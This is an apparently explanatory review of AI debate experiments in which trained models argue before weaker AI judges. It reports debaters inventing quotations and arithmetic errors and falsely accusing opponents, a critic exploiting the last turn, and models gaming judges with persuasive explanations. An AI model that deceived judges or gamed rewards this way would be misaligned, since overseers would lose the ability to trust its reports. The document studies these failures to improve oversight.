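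Training overrode Bob's instructions to be honest. Most of his prompts told him that his main duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often confirmed them, but later he rarely conceded anything, because his reward depended on the judge voting against Alice. He found real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A second prompt, which only told him to argue against the solution, led to the same behavior.

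The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. But she learned to argue badly too, and her replies relied on capital letters, bold type and accusations against Bob.

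In another test, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong answer. At first she did, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and she solved problems about as well as in the ordinary runs. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Despite training, he kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them, but Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

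This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because training can easily override a prompt when following it lowers the reward. Training might not remove a model's own habit of misleading, particularly if the model had learned to behave well whenever it expected to be checked. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild and leave learned misalignment to future work.

They also asked how hard it is to convince a judge of the truth. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers with reasonable accuracy when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Knowing the answer was therefore not enough to convince the judge. Perhaps the judge changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes were too noisy for Bob to learn from. An honest debater could have the same difficulty even if its opponent told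 no lies.

When a model trains against a judge, the bad habits it learns may also carry over to new problems more easily than the skills do. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, models that learned from the correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while models that learned to convince the judge lost less of their ability to convince it. A judge that trusts confident language probably trusts it on every kind of problem, whereas a mathematical method may work on only one. A small number of questions where deception is rewarded could therefore affect a model's behavior on many others.

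The experiment doesn't show that debate made Alice's explanations true. The judge decided whether her final answer was correct, so Alice could win with flawed reasoning that happened to end in the right number. She was still taking unjustified shortcuts late in training.

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one that another team ran in 2026. In that experiment, the debaters also worked on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The AI that proposed solutions became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, so it had no incentive to assess solutions fairly.

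The proposer probably kept improving because a good solution still gave it the best chance of winning, even as that chance fell. This improvement matters if developers plan to use only the trained AI's first answers, as they would after most debate training, but it would not reassure anyone who wanted to rely on the verdicts. Each setup had only one training run, and the problems were easy for the debaters, so the team limited how long they could reason. Kenton and colleagues think this helps explain why the two experiments had different results.

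### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied which critics are useful, without training any models. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of it said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this setup with a consultant that argued for its own solution. This is a fairer test than the usual one because no model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

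The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, it raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones. With a simpler prompt, the gain in one of these pairs was about 7 points. The critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers rejected hardly changed. This is the better kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that the mistake is acceptable.

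In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. Because these differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

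Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a single critique may be enough when the debaters haven't been trained. Kenton and colleagues did find a benefit from letting Alice reply, but their Bob had learned to invent errors, which gave her something to correct.

### AI judges and plausible explanations

A judge that checks claims must also resist explanations that merely sound right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges on questions about medical scans, charts and other images. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer. These stayed the same, and only the explanation that came with the answer changed. The table shows the average results.

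| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Argument using a persuasion technique | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. Developers who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

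Cai and colleagues separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to distinguish how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If W is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and R the share of right ones, then

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

strictness = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Using the averages in the table, a plain justification changes discrimination from 0.54 to 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance, but lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations didn't clearly help the judges tell right from wrong. They mostly lowered the standard that an answer had to meet.

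The content of the explanation mattered. Empty text that looked like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. The researchers tried 41 techniques, including threats, and the more rhetorical ones were no more effective. Sabour and colleagues found much the same with people.

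Being able to answer a question only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations for wrong answers. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 77% of those with a persuasive one. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the problem before judging, helped on average but not for every model.

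Two of the more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Much of the average effect came from the open models, most of which were small. Stronger judges may therefore be less susceptible to explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images. If training used one of the more susceptible judges, a model could raise its reward by adding a plausible justification to every answer.

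### Debate in front of AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debates that had made their human judges more accurate. The results varied by model among AI judges that the researchers had not told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
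| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of the judges already answered most of the questions correctly, so debate could lower their accuracy much more than it could raise it. The human participants had started below 50%, which makes their results hard to compare with the models' results.

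The researchers also gave some AI judges a false general belief in their instructions, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after it read a debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. It is unclear what this shows about prejudice, because a model that keeps to the false belief may just be following its instructions, whereas a mistaken person has no such instructions.

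Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Discussion helped panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Mixed panels of AI judges may therefore be worth their extra cost, but the gain was modest, and accuracy remained far below that of most single judges whose instructions contained no false belief.

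### What carries over to human judges

Some weaknesses of AI judges are unlikely to affect people. For example, few human judges would mistake a sentence in Alice's solution for their own verdict. But long arguments, which swayed the AI judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, seem to sway people too. Plausible explanations also affect both people and AIs, though nobody has shown that the effects are similar in size.

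During training, a model can also try arguments on the same unchanging AI judge many thousands of times, whereas a person would get tired, compare notes with colleagues or start to notice the pattern. But developers who want human verdicts at this scale would have to train a model to predict them, as Irving and colleagues proposed, and the debaters would then learn to persuade the predictor. The predictor would share some errors with people because it had learned from their judgments. It would also make errors that people wouldn't, and arguments that exploited those might look absurd to a person.

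Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the second kind matters, because their models learned from automated rewards and then misled real people. They did not test debate, however, so we don't know how many of the misleading answers a trained critic would have exposed. A very capable critic would probably meet the first condition that Elasky and colleagues identified, which is being better than the human judge at spotting wrong answers. It is less certain that the judge would check the critic's claims, and the judge may not be able to on a problem they can't follow.

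Researchers could test this by training debaters against a model that predicts human verdicts and saving copies of the debaters at several stages. New groups of people would then judge debates by each copy on questions with known answers. If people accepted more wrong answers from the later copies, training would have taught the debaters to exploit errors that people and the predictor share. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 360 independent judgments of wrong answers for each copy. If people's acceptance rate stayed the same while the predictor's rose, the debaters would mostly have learned to fool the predictor, and developers could correct the predictor with new human verdicts during training.
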